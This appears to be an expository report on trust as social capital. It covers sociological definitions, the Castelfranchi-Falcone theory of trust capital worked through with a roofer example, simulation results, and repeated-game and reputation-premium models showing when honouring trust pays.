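# Trust as Social Capital: How Trustworthy and Benevolent Behaviour Benefits the Agents That Show It

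## What does it mean to call trust a form of capital?

Social capital is a term in sociology and economics for the resources that people or groups can draw on because of their relationships, shared norms and trust in one another. In a 1916 article on local support for rural schools, L. J. Hanifan used the term for the goodwill and fellowship among neighbours that make a person's other possessions matter in daily life. It became popular in the 1990s, when the World Bank ran a long research project on social capital. Part of the subject is what a single agent (a person, a firm, or nowadays a program acting on someone's behalf) gains when others trust it.

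The sociologist James Coleman described a loan that shows how trust can act as capital. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 to get a vessel out of an Amsterdam repair yard. He telephoned the manager of the Norwegian department at Hambros, a London merchant bank. The manager arranged the payment while the shipowner waited on the line, then told him to call his captain with sailing orders. The bank had no signed agreement, only the shipowner's intention to repay and the manager's belief that he was honest and had the means. A builder is in the same position as the shipowner, with smaller sums, when a timber merchant lets him pay at the end of the month on his word alone.

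The argument that trust is capital generalises from cases like these. The shipowner had presumably paid earlier debts, perhaps including some he could have dodged, and paying them cost him money at the time. His conduct led other people to trust him, and that trust later got him a loan that a stranger could have got only with documents and security, if at all. He gave up money at one time and gained something durable that benefited him later, which is roughly what economists mean by capital. The argument then extends from honesty to kindness: someone known for looking after other people's interests should also find partners more easily and on better terms. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, thought "capital" was the wrong word here. Their reasons deserve a proper answer, but the other terms need to be defined first.

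### Trust, trustworthiness, reputation and benevolence

A trustor makes itself vulnerable by relying on another party, the trustee. Trust is the trustor's expectation that the trustee will act well, when that expectation is strong enough to act on. The sociologist Diego Gambetta includes this threshold in his definition, quoted in Social Capital Research's *Trust and trustworthiness*: to trust a person is to believe he is likely enough to do something beneficial that cooperating with him is worth considering.

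The probability needed to justify trusting someone depends on the stakes. Coleman later gave the rule for a trustor who counts only gains and losses, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Let *p* be the probability that the trustee honours the trust, *G* the trustor's gain if he does and *L* the loss if he does not. Relying on him is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* must be greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*). Suppose, with invented figures, that Hambros stood to earn £2,000 on the loan and to lose the whole £200,000 on a default. The manager then needed to be more than 99 per cent sure that the loan would be repaid. If he was only 95 per cent sure, he should have refused or charged over £10,500. Small differences in how much people trust someone can therefore decide whether a deal happens.

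Cohen and Dienhart (2012) argue that to trust someone is to invite him to accept an obligation, rather than to hold an expectation about him. Their example is people who counted on the Seattle Mariners to win baseball's World Series. These people made themselves vulnerable because of a belief, and the team disappointed them by losing but did not wrong them. The obligation view seems to explain why a broken promise feels like betrayal when a lost match does not. The expectation matters more, though, for what being trusted is worth, since the banker's estimate of *p* decides whether he pays the shipyard. The rest of this report therefore defines trust by expectation, and treats obligation as one reason why people punish a breach more harshly than bad luck.

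Trustworthiness is an agent's disposition to honour trust, whether or not anyone believes the agent has it. Reputation is what others believe about an agent based on past conduct they have seen or heard about. People often treat the two as the same in ordinary speech, and so do some specialists. Social Capital Research, for example, explains a person's trustworthiness as his reputation and track record. But the two can easily differ, since a swindler early in his career can have an excellent reputation, and an honest immigrant has none on the day she arrives.

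Benevolence is concern for another's interests. Benevolent behaviour is conduct that serves those interests at some sacrifice to oneself, whatever the motive, so a shopkeeper who gives generous refunds only to attract customers behaves benevolently without being benevolent. In *“Individual” Social Capital, “Social” Networks, and Their Linkages to Economic Game*, the economist Masahiko Aoki (2011) similarly distinguishes altruism, which is unconditional kindness, from the reciprocity of people who give because they expect something back.

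The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman combined these ideas in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and they identified three qualities that a trustor looks for in a trustee: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, such as keeping one's word. The Hambros manager believed in the shipowner's ability to repay and in his integrity, but nothing in the story suggests that he believed in his benevolence. Benevolence hardly matters for a loan, because the terms are clear. It matters more where no promise covers what may come up, as with a doctor, or a friend who has the house keys for the summer.

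People also rely on one another for reasons that have little to do with character. *The Economics of Social Capital* (Dasgupta, 2005) lists five reasons a promise can be credible. The parties may care about each other, as in a household. They may be generally disposed to keep their word, through evolution or upbringing. A state may enforce the contract. The promiser may want to protect a valuable reputation. Or the parties may expect to deal with each other indefinitely and be ready to punish cheating. A shopper who pays by card in a supermarket relies mostly on the law and learns almost nothing about the grocer. A good reputation is valuable where the law cannot enforce a promise, or can do so only slowly and at great expense.

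### Two games

Researchers study trust and benevolence with two simple games. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (1999), in *What is Social Capital?*, used a version in which the sender can pass on anything from $0 to $15 and the experimenter matches every dollar. If the sender passes on $10, the recipient gets $20. If she returns $12, he gains $2 and she keeps $8. If she returns nothing, he loses $10 and she keeps all $20. In many other versions, the experimenter triples the money. Researchers measure trust by the amount sent and trustworthiness by the amount returned.

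A recipient who cares only about money and will never meet the sender again keeps everything. A sender who foresees this sends nothing, and the two forgo money they could have gained. *Making democracy work* (Putnam, 1994) quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century example of the same problem, in which two farmers need each other's help with their harvests on different days. Neither feels any kindness for the other or expects gratitude, so neither helps first, and both lose their crops.

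In the donation game, which has no first step of trust, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give another player a larger benefit *b*. If *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, a gift leaves the donor one point poorer and the recipient three points richer, so the pair gains two. When two players decide simultaneously whether to give to each other, each ends with 2 points if both give and 0 if neither does. If only one gives, he ends with −1 and the other with 3. Each player is one point better off not giving, whatever the other does. Experimenters and theorists often design the game so that the recipient can never repay the donor, which means any reward for generosity must come from someone else.

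In both games, an agent who behaves well immediately gives something up, so a player who thinks only of the current round has no reason to behave well. Trustworthiness and benevolence can therefore benefit the agent only outside that round, through what other people know or believe about the agent.

### Who has the capital?

Sociologists and economists agree fairly well that relationships are a resource. They disagree about whose.

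In *The Forms of Capital* (1986), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu defined social capital as the actual or potential resources that come with a durable network of mutual acquaintance and recognition. He stressed that its owners can convert it into other goods, including money. He had in mind old boys' networks and the like, which he thought helped wealthy families pass on their advantages. Honour worked similarly in his earlier studies of the Kabyle, a Berber people of Algeria, where a family's good name could bring it extra hands at harvest time or a better marriage. Bourdieu thus treated standing as an asset, but one that a family could also fake. He described families that bought a second pair of oxen after the harvest, supposedly to tread the grain, so that their crop would look plentiful during the marriage negotiations of late summer. They sold the oxen for lack of fodder before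 the autumn ploughing, when the animals would actually have been useful.

Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, defined social capital by its function, much as a chair is defined by its use. In his account, it is any aspect of a social structure that helps the people or organisations within it do what they want to do. His best-known example is the obligation. If A does something for B and trusts B to reciprocate, A holds what Coleman compared to a "credit slip" for some future performance by B. Someone who has done many favours can call in many such slips when he needs them. A Speaker of the US House of Representatives has more than the usual means of doing favours, so he can build up obligations among other legislators and later turn them into votes for a bill that would otherwise stall.

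A slip is worth only as much as the debtor's readiness to honour it. If A has trusted unwisely, he holds bad debts. Coleman therefore made this form of social capital depend on two quantities, the number of obligations outstanding and the trustworthiness of the surroundings, and he illustrated the second with rotating credit associations, which are common in Southeast Asia. The members meet monthly, everyone pays into a pot, and one member takes all of it, until everyone has had a turn. With ten members paying £10 each, the first to collect walks away with £100 after putting in £10. If she never comes back, the other nine have lost £90 among them. Such a club can exist only where people are confident that early winners will go on paying. (Coleman thought that this confidence grows where everyone knows everyone else, so that news of a defection gets around.)

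Putnam, a political scientist, treated social capital as an asset of the community rather than of the person. Dasgupta quotes his early definition, which covers features of social organisation "such as trust, norms, and networks" that make coordinated action easier. A town or region can have more or less social capital, and even a resident who joins no groups benefits from living among people who cooperate. Dasgupta reasonably objects that the definition combines a belief (trust), rules of behaviour (norms) and links between people (networks) without giving a reason for adding them together.

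Glaeser and colleagues argued that individuals, not communities, decide to invest in social capital, by spending time and energy on connecting with others. They therefore defined it for individuals instead, as the social characteristics, such as charisma, status and access to networks, that allow a person "to extract private returns from interactions with others". On this definition, a community's total is hard to work out, because one member's gain can be another's loss. Their example is a slick car salesman, who has plenty of social capital himself but probably lowers that of any group he joins.

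Their model of the trust game shows that this kind of capital is very different from honesty. The recipient weighs the money she could keep against her goodwill towards the sender and what he may do to her afterwards. She returns more if she is generous by nature, if the two are likely to meet again, if the sender is charming, and if he can reward or punish her. The sender's charm and power are assets because they lead other people to behave in a trustworthy way towards him, and he can have plenty of both even if he is quite unreliable himself.

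Coleman's credit slip belongs to the person who helped, not to the person trusted to repay. When Hambros paid the yard, the bank acquired a £200,000 claim on the shipowner. His own asset was his good name, which had made the bank willing to lend to him. People in finance routinely distinguish the two: a loan is an asset of the lender, and a credit rating is useful to the borrower. Writers on social capital have been less careful, and much of what they say in praise of people who do favours does not automatically apply to people who keep promises. Some use "trust capital" or "relational capital" for the trustee's asset alone, and a few have tried to treat it as a measurable quantity.

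Benevolence can produce both assets at once. A woman who drives her neighbour to hospital is then owed a favour. If others on the street hear about it, she also gains a reputation for helpfulness, which people who owe her nothing may act on.

Calling trust a form of capital leaves open whether trust or trustworthiness produces the benefits. The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that most of what people write in praise of trust is really about trustworthiness. Trusting people more does not help if they are dishonest. In a town where half the people were dishonest, a campaign that persuaded everyone to lend freely would enrich that half and ruin the rest, and after that nobody would lend. Where people are reliable, others tend to find this out and trust them without being urged to. Putnam's wording changed in the same direction. His earlier definition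 used "trust", while his definition of 2000 refers to networks and to norms of reciprocity and "trustworthiness".

The trust game shows why Hardin's point needs some qualification. In a single round, the money that the experimenter adds depends only on how much the sender hands over. The pair's total gain is the same whether the recipient sends back half or nothing, so trust creates the gain and trustworthiness affects only how it is divided. Hardin's description fits better over repeated rounds, because senders who get nothing back stop sending. Trustworthiness also produces little unless other people can recognise it. An honest immigrant whom no bank believes gets no loan, and her honesty produces nothing until somebody takes a chance on her. This is why reputation, despite its errors, matters so much to the argument.

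### Is it really capital?

Arrow and Solow raised their objections in the volume of essays from the World Bank's project. According to *Eight Criticisms of Social Capital* (2012), Arrow argued that capital extends over time, requires its owner to make a deliberate sacrifice now for a later benefit, and can be transferred to somebody else. He concluded that social capital met none of these conditions and recommended dropping the metaphor. Solow asked what social capital is a stock of and what its rate of return is. He suspected that trust and the willingness to cooperate were better described as "behavior patterns", a phrase that Aoki quotes. The sociologist Claude Fischer also mocked the term, asking where he could borrow some social capital and at what interest rate.

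Duration is the easiest part of the test to meet. The Hambros manager acted on what he already believed about the shipowner. Chou, writing on social capital and economic growth, notes that even the sceptics acknowledge that social capital, like physical and human capital, can yield a stream of future benefits.

It is harder to show that trust involves sacrifice. Arrow observed that the rewards of social interaction are mostly "intrinsic", since people see their friends because they like them and gain useful contacts as a by-product. Aoki replies that social exchange takes time, effort and gifts, that people do invest in it for future benefit, and that what they have built up decays if they stop. He even defines a person's social capital as the present value of all the emotional payoffs that person can expect from others. His reply is stronger for honouring trust than for friendship, because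 the sacrifice can be measured in money. The recipient who sends back $12 has $12 less than if she had kept it.

But Arrow required the sacrifice to be *intended*, which means that motive matters. A merchant who repays a debt so that people will lend to him again has invested in Arrow's sense. If he repays only because he thinks it wrong not to, he has invested nothing, and the later loans are a windfall. On a strict reading, then, only calculated trustworthiness builds capital, which is odd, since either merchant ends up with the same standing at the bank. It seems better to drop the condition about intention, because an asset can have value whatever the motive for creating it, just as a wood planted for the view is still worth money as timber.

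Nobody can sell a friendship, and the shipowner could not have sold his standing at Hambros to another shipowner, although he could have lent it, in a sense, by vouching for him. A firm's name, however, can be sold, and brand names often change hands. Dasgupta points out that an owner who does not care what people think of him after his death may still deal honestly until he retires, because a buyer will pay for a business with a good name but not for one with a bad name. That price depends on customers shunning firms that have cheated. Dasgupta insists that there is always another stable state, in which customers do not bother to do this and no owner bothers to stay honest. The sale also transfers only the seller's reputation, not his trustworthiness, so customers go on trusting a name whose new owner may not deserve it.

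Arrow's condition may be too strict. Economists have long accepted education and skill as "human capital", even though a surgeon can only hire out her skill, not sell it. Bowles, an economist who also wants to abandon the term, objects that an individual can possess capital alone, as Robinson Crusoe had an axe and a fishing net, while trust describes a relationship. But bank deposits and government bonds are relationships too, and Crusoe could not have owned either. The historical objection in *What is Capital?* (Hodgson, 2014) is harder to answer. In medieval and early modern times, capital meant money invested, or available for investment, in a business, and business people still use the word that way. By that standard, the £200,000 was capital and the shipowner's good name was a means of getting it. The argument about returns does not depend on this definition, but the distinction is a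 good reason not to add reputations and bank balances together as though they were the same kind of thing.

Solow's questions about stock and return have had the weakest answers. Pérez, Serrano and colleagues (2006), in *Measurement of Social Capital and Growth*, constructed a measure modelled on physical capital, using a cost of investment, a rate of depreciation, expected income, inequality, and the size and density of networks. The measure is based on the conditions under which people ought to find it worthwhile to trust each other, so someone who doubts the model has little reason to accept the total. Dasgupta, who is sympathetic to the subject, calls social capital "fiendishly difficult to measure" because economists do not quite know what they should be measuring. Ostrom and Ahn, in *The Meaning of Social Capital and its Link to Collective Action*, quote Solow's complaint about "vague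 ideas" and "casual empiricism" and concede that many of the criticisms are valid, but maintain that careful definition can rescue the concept. The economist Joel Sobel, also cited in *Eight Criticisms of Social Capital*, was more relaxed. He thought that the analogy does not justify the terminology, but that a vague keyword is no reason to condemn good research.

These difficulties are most serious for Putnam's version, in which the stock is a whole community's norms, links and beliefs, and nobody in particular receives the return. They are less serious for a single agent's reputation. In that case, the stock is what a definite set of people believe about the agent, and the return is the difference between the terms they offer it and the terms they would offer a stranger. That difference is clearly defined, though hard to measure in practice.

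Trust, unlike a machine, need not wear out with use. The economist Albert Hirschman classed it among "moral resources", whose supply grows with use and shrinks with neglect, and Putnam adopted the idea. Aoki agrees that trust shrinks with neglect. Whether it grows with use depends on the kind of use. Each time the shipowner borrows and repays, the bank has one more repayment to judge him by, and his reputation improves a little. By contrast, calling in a favour cancels the credit slip. A man who borrows on his good name without meaning to repay gives up his whole reputation for cash, and when he telephones for the loan, the bank cannot tell him from an honest borrower.

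## How can being trusted be an asset of a single agent?

Hambros paid the shipyard because of what the bank's manager believed about the shipowner, so the shipowner's asset was someone else's belief. In 2006, Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rino Falcone and Francesca Marzo developed a theory of this kind of asset. Castelfranchi and Falcone, researchers at Italy's National Research Council, had until then mostly studied how an agent should choose whom to rely on. With Marzo, they studied what the trustee gains when others are willing to rely on it.

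Roughly, an agent benefits from being trusted when others need something it can do, know that they need it, and believe that it will do it. *Trust as Individual Asset in a Network* (Marzo and Castelfranchi, 2013) calls this asset relational capital, distinguishes it from the social capital of a whole group, and describes being trusted as a form of power. Castelfranchi and Falcone also gave it a chapter in *Trust Theory* (2010). The formulas below come from *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022), which applies the theory to both people and computer programs.

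### Who needs whom

In this theory, an agent has the power to do a task when it has the necessary skill and resources. Falcone and Castelfranchi express skill as a degree of ability, meaning the probability that the agent will succeed, and they say the agent has the power only if that probability is above a high threshold. The agent must also know it has this power to be able to use it. For example, someone who doesn't know he can mend his own roof will call a roofer.

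An agent that lacks a power depends on one that has it. This dependence is objective, meaning that it exists whether or not either agent is aware of it. An agent that has its own means still depends on another if those means are less convenient.

Suppose a roofer needs his accounts done and three bookkeepers live nearby. Ada and Bruno have leaking roofs, while Clara's is sound. The roofer depends on the bookkeepers for his accounts (any one of them will do), and Ada and Bruno depend on him for their roofs. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this reciprocal dependence. It is the basis of exchange, in which neither side cares about the other's goal for its own sake, so the roofer could let Ada do his accounts and then not fix her roof. If they instead shared a house and could mend its roof only by working together, they would have a common goal, and cheating would defeat the cheat's own purpose.

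The theory's measure of an agent's bargaining position is its "objective potential for negotiation". For an agent *i* that needs a task *s*, it is

OPN(*i*, *s*) = Σ ObjDep(*l*, *i*, *k*) × DoA(*l*, *s*) × DoA(*i*, *k*) / (1 + *p*ₗ)

The sum runs over every agent *l* that can do *s*. ObjDep is 1 if *l* depends on *i* for some task *k* of its own, and 0 otherwise. DoA(*l*, *s*) is *l*'s ability to do what *i* needs, and DoA(*i*, *k*) is *i*'s ability to do what *l* needs. *p*ₗ is the number of rivals who want something else from *l* at the same time and can also offer help in return.

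Suppose the roofer's ability at mending roofs is 0.9. Ada's ability at accounts is also 0.9 and nobody else is asking for her time, so she adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Bruno's ability at accounts is 0.6, so he would add 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, but an electrician has offered to rewire his house in exchange for a tax return, which halves his contribution to 0.27. Clara is a good bookkeeper but needs nothing from the roofer, so she adds nothing. The roofer's total is 1.08, and it would be 1.35 without the electrician.

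But people don't bargain over needs they are unaware of. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore define a smaller set of agents with whom the roofer can negotiate. For Ada to belong to it, she must believe that she can do the accounts and that she needs the roofer, and he must believe both things about her. If Bruno has not noticed his leak, he is not in this set, and the roofer's potential falls to 0.81. Pointing out the leak to Bruno restores it to 1.08.

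The formula for the smaller set handles mistaken beliefs less well. If Clara wrongly thinks that her roof is about to fall in, she will offer her services as eagerly as Ada does, but she still counts as zero because the formula multiplies by objective dependence. It therefore measures the exchanges that would meet a real need, and understates the bargaining power of a roofer who frightens people into thinking their roofs are unsafe.

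### Trust capital as a sum of beliefs

Ada needs a roofer, but to rely on this one she also has to believe that he will turn up. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore add a degree of willingness, again between 0 and 1. An agent is an acceptable partner only if others rate both its ability and its willingness above their thresholds.

Willingness is broader than benevolence. The roofer may be willing because he likes Ada, because he keeps his promises on principle, or because he needs his accounts done and expects her to do them. Falcone and Castelfranchi write a formula for the last motive, in which an agent is motivated because it believes that it depends on the other party and that the other party is also motivated. *Social Trust* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2001) described a stronger form of trust, a feeling that the other party is benevolent and intends to adopt one's goals and interests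 as its own. The later formulas represent willingness as a single number, whatever the motive, so a high score does not distinguish a kind roofer from one who is short of work.

Now suppose that a storm damages Clara's roof, so that all three bookkeepers need the roofer. His "objective trust capital" for the task is

OTC(*i*, *s*) = Σ Belᵥ[DoA(*i*, *s*) × DoW(*i*, *s*)]

where DoW is the degree of willingness and Belᵥ means "as agent *v* believes". Each agent's two estimates are multiplied, and the products are added up over all the agents.

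| | Ability she or he sees in the roofer | Willingness she or he sees | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Bruno | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Clara | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Trust capital | | | 1.25 |

With three agents, his capital can be at most 3. Clara thinks he is an excellent roofer but that he will take her deposit and disappear. If he can raise her estimate of his willingness to 0.7, the product of her two estimates becomes 0.63 and his capital rises to 1.70. Convincing her that his workmanship is perfect would add only 0.02. Because the two estimates are multiplied, an agent whose skill nobody doubts has the most to gain from a better reputation for reliability or kindness.

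This is also why the theory keeps the estimates of competence and willingness separate. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) objected to economists and game theorists who reduce trust to one opaque number, and argued that a trustor needs a theory of the trustee's mind. A customer who thought the roofer willing but incompetent (0.2 for competence and 0.9 for willingness) would contribute the same 0.18 as Clara, but the roofer would have to show this customer his work rather than his good faith. The standard trust game, which a section of *Trust Theory* calls a Procrustean bed, cannot separate the two cases because every recipient is able to send money back.

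"Objective" is a slightly misleading name for this sum. It means that other people really hold these beliefs, and they may all be wrong. The roofer's own picture of his standing is his "subjective trust capital":

STC(*i*, *s*) = Σ Belᵢ{Belᵥ[DoA(*i*, *s*) × DoW(*i*, *s*)]}

If the roofer imagines that Bruno and Clara think as highly of him as Ada does, he will estimate his capital at 2.16 when it is 1.25, and he may quote a price so high that they both hire someone else. Another roofer might not realize he has this capital and so charge too little.

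The sum is a crude guide to how much business he will get. If all three require at least 0.6 for both ability and willingness, only Ada will hire him now. Raising Clara's estimate of his willingness from 0.2 to 0.5 would add 0.27 to his capital but bring him no work, while raising Bruno's from 0.5 to 0.65 would add only about 0.1 but bring him a customer. Falcone and Castelfranchi define the set of potential trustors separately, and that set is probably more useful than the sum for deciding where to spend effort.

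The formula is also not quite consistent with its explanation in words. It adds up the beliefs of every agent in the population, whereas the explanation includes only agents who depend on the trustee. The restricted version seems better, because people whose roofs are sound may admire the roofer, but their admiration earns him nothing until they need repairs.

### How an agent builds the capital and loses it

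The most obvious way to build trust capital is to become better at the task, or more willing to do it, and let people see the results. Past performance is evidence, and news of it spreads as reputation. An agent must also be visible, which can mean moving to another town or line of work. It can also acquire a certificate or some other costly signal, which usually involves a third party whom customers already trust. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect a more trusted third party's certificate to cost more and be worth more.

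Goodwill is harder to certify than skill. The theory's main example of how to show it is a gift. If the roofer clears Clara's gutters without being asked, she may feel that she owes him something. She may also conclude that a man who gives when he does not have to is unlikely to run off with her deposit. Only this conclusion raises his capital, and it depends on how she reads his motive. If she decides that he did it only to win her over, his unpaid work will have lowered her trust in him.

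Other attempts can backfire in a similar way. A certificate from a body that customers despise can leave its holder worse off than having no certificate. A roofer who spends a year trying to move into kitchen fitting loses that time, and his old customers may feel deserted.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also list methods that have nothing to do with being trustworthy. An agent can lower other people's opinion of its competitors' skill or motives. It can create a desire in someone who cannot satisfy it alone. It can also make another agent dependent by depriving it of a resource or skill, or by persuading it that it has lost one. They add that this last belief need not be true. A software firm that stores its customers' records in a format no other program can read has made them dependent on it, even if it is honest about everything else.

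### Capital that rests on false beliefs

The theory treats all these methods together because the asset consists of beliefs. As Falcone and Castelfranchi write, relational capital "can be manipulated by manipulating beliefs". The roofer's capital rises from 1.25 to 1.70 when Clara puts his willingness at 0.7. The formula gives the same result whether he earned that rating by coming back three times to fix a neighbour's leak for free or got it more cheaply by paying a cousin to praise him.

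An agent can also gain capital by convincing people that they need him when they don't. Suppose the roofer persuades Dora that her sound roof is unsafe, and she puts his ability at 0.8 and his willingness at 0.7. If the sum covers only people who depend on him, and believing that they do is enough, Dora adds 0.56 and brings his capital to 2.26, a larger gain than he made by reassuring Clara.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to infer from the theory that being trustworthy benefits an agent. The theory supports only the weaker claim that an agent benefits from *appearing* trustworthy to people who need something. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish an agent's real trustworthiness, which is its actual ability and willingness, from the beliefs that make up its capital. Suppose the roofer's real ability is 0.9 and his real willingness is 0.8. If all three bookkeepers knew this,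 his capital would be 2.16, so his current capital of 1.25 is 0.91 less than he deserves. A swindler with the same ability but a real willingness of 0.2 would have a capital of only 0.54 if the bookkeepers were well informed, so with 1.25 he has 0.71 more than he deserves.

The two men's standing should diverge as customers see their work. The formulas leave this out because they describe a single moment. How quickly customers revise their estimates depends on how easily they can check the work. They soon notice when a roofer never comes back, but they may take ten years to discover that he used cheap nails. Falcone and Castelfranchi recognise that an overrated agent can either acquire the skills people already credit it with or exploit their overestimate, counting on them to monitor it poorly.

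Benevolence has one advantage that does not depend on monitoring. An agent that really cares about Dora does not want to frighten her, so it has no reason to use some of the methods on the list. This protects Dora, but the agent may well lose business as a result.

### When one agent's capital harms the group

In *Trust and relational capital*, Castelfranchi (2011) warned that an individual's trust capital can conflict with the group's. A group usually does best when its members can trust one another widely, but a single member may do better if the others trust only him.

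Suppose a town has two roofers, and Ada, Bruno and Clara each give both of them a product of 0.6. Each roofer then has a capital of 1.8, and the town has 3.6. One roofer spreads false rumours that cut his rival's product to 0.2 with each customer, which leaves the rival with 0.6 and the town with 2.4. The slanderer's own capital is still 1.8, so by this measure he has gained nothing, but his customers no longer have a good alternative to him. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a fall in the *customer's* potential for negotiation, which seems right, because Ada pays the slanderer's higher prices while a competent roofer sits idle.

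If the rumours had been true, the town would have been better off for hearing them, even though the total would still have fallen to 2.4. Hardin's point about dishonest towns implies that more trust is not always better for the group. The conflict arises when an agent gains by making other people's beliefs less accurate, or by keeping trust that others deserve just as much. It can also arise without lying. If everybody insists on the same honest roofer, they all wait months for him, and when he retires nobody knows whom else to trust.

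### How far anyone has tested the theory

The theory has had very little testing. Seven years after the first version, Marzo and Castelfranchi still listed laboratory experiments and simulations as future work, and in 2022 Falcone and Castelfranchi were still planning a computer model.

Falcone and Sapienza (2023), in *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies*, simulated six agents, three labelled human and three artificial, that had to arrange coloured blocks on a table. Each began with five blocks and needed others to provide plans or blocks, or to move shapes that its own kind could not move. Agents posted requests on a shared board and traded help. Each had a fixed competence, which the others estimated from its record as (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2). An agent with no record scores 0.5 and needs three successes without a failure to get above 0.75.

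Falcone and Sapienza varied how choosy the agents were. Lenient agents accepted any partner rated above 0.25, and strict agents required 0.75. The scores below are out of 6 and averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Minimum rating for a partner | Unlimited exchanges | One exchange only | One exchange, competence fixed at 0.4 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.22 | not run |
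| 0.75 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.57 |

Being strict hurt agents when exchanges were unlimited. Strict agents' partners succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for lenient agents' partners, but strict agents delegated only 6 per cent of their tasks, while lenient agents delegated 32 per cent. When each agent could use an exchange only once and picked at random among the partners it found acceptable, being strict helped by about 3 per cent in one version and 1 per cent in the other.

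Falcone and Sapienza conclude that in such a world an agent does better to have skills that others need than to concentrate on seeming trustworthy. This conclusion is stronger than their design supports, because they varied how demanding the trustors were but did not vary any trustee's reputation. In the runs with unlimited exchanges, even the lenient agents asked their most trusted partner first, so a good record probably did bring more requests, but they did not measure what those requests were worth. They also assumed that no agent was malicious and left out willingness, so the study does not cover the half of the theory that concerns benevolence.

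An agent in the simulation lost almost nothing when an exchange failed, because it could try again. Coleman's rule already implies that nearly any partner is worth a try when the possible loss is close to zero. The Hambros manager had more to lose, so he had to be more careful about whom he trusted.

*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) later applied the theory's division of trust into competence and willingness to large language models, but it examines how they reason about trust, not whether the trusted party gains. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) is more relevant to that question, although it was not designed to test the theory. It gave trust scores to LLM agents negotiating in groups and examined their private reasoning. Some proposers gave up on the vote of a party with a low score and sought the others' votes instead. Hard bargainers rejected offers from such a party even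 when the offers were better than their own fallback, so the distrust hurt them as well.

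## When does honouring trust pay better than abusing it?

The formulas for trust capital describe an agent's standing at a single moment. Whether a selfish agent should keep that standing or exploit it for immediate gain depends on what happens afterwards. Economists study this choice with a trust game that the trustee plays repeatedly.

Suppose the trustee earns 10 in every round by honouring trust. If it abuses trust, it earns 25 in that round and nothing afterwards, because nobody trusts it again. Which choice is better depends on how much the later rounds matter to the trustee now. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round counts today. For example, a roofer who values next year's pound at 95p and has a 90 per cent chance of still being in business next year has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

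Honouring trust in every round is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

Honest dealing for ever is worth at least 25 when δ is at least 0.6. At a δ of 0.5 it is worth only 20, so the trustee should cheat. At 0.9 it is worth 100.

A larger temptation requires more patience. If one abuse brought in 100 instead of 25, δ would have to be at least 0.9, which is why a clerk who has handled petty cash honestly for years may still steal the payroll. The chance of a fresh start elsewhere also makes cheating more attractive. If the trustee could earn 4 a round in another town after cheating, the threshold for δ would rise from 0.6 to about 0.71.

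The trustee in this calculation cares only about its own earnings. A trustee that disliked cheating would stay honest at a lower δ, but whether that dislike benefits the trustee is a separate question.

So far we have assumed that everyone learns of the abuse at once. Now suppose that they learn of it only with probability *q*, and that δ is 0.9. A trustee that cheats once earns 15 more than it would have by being honest, but with probability *q* it loses all its future earnings, which are worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 today. Honouring trust therefore pays if 90*q* is at least 15, which means *q* must be at least 1/6. If the chance of exposure were only one in ten, a trustee that cheated every time until it was exposed could expect to earn 25/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 132, compared with 100 for honesty.

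| Discount factor | Value today of the future at risk | Lowest *q* at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.167 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 0.015 |

Very patient trustees stay honest even if people rarely discover abuse. At a discount factor (δ) of 0.6, a single chance of escaping notice is enough to make abuse pay better than honouring trust.

### Why an honest seller must earn more than cost

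The trustee in the example has something to lose because honest dealing earns it 10 a round. But in a competitive market, rivals should push the price down until it just covers the cost of production. A seller would then make no profit on honest sales, so it would lose nothing if its customers left.

Klein and Leffler (1981) examined this problem in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. In their model, no court enforces promises about quality, managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, and buyers can verify only a minimum level of quality before they buy. Anyone who gets a bad product can tell every other buyer for free. Even so, a firm that sells at cost always cheats. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality, so no firm makes anything better.

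A firm supplies high quality only if the price is far enough above cost that future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay to keep the firm honest. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than many workmen of equal or greater skill because of the precious metals in their care.

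The economist Carl Shapiro worked out how large the premium has to be. As Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains, it has to discourage cheating and also repay the seller for building a reputation in the first place. If *c* is the cost of the good product, *c*₀ the cost of the worst product that buyers will accept and *r* the interest rate per period, the price is

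*p* = *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀)

Suppose a good kettle costs £10 to make, a shoddy one that looks the same costs £6, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The premium is 10 per cent of the £4 difference, so the good kettle sells for £10.40. A firm that stays honest earns 40p now and 40p in every later period, which is worth £4.40 today. A firm that secretly switches to shoddy kettles makes £4.40 (£10.40 − £6) on the first one and then has to leave the market. The two strategies are worth the same, so 40p is the smallest premium that keeps the firm honest.

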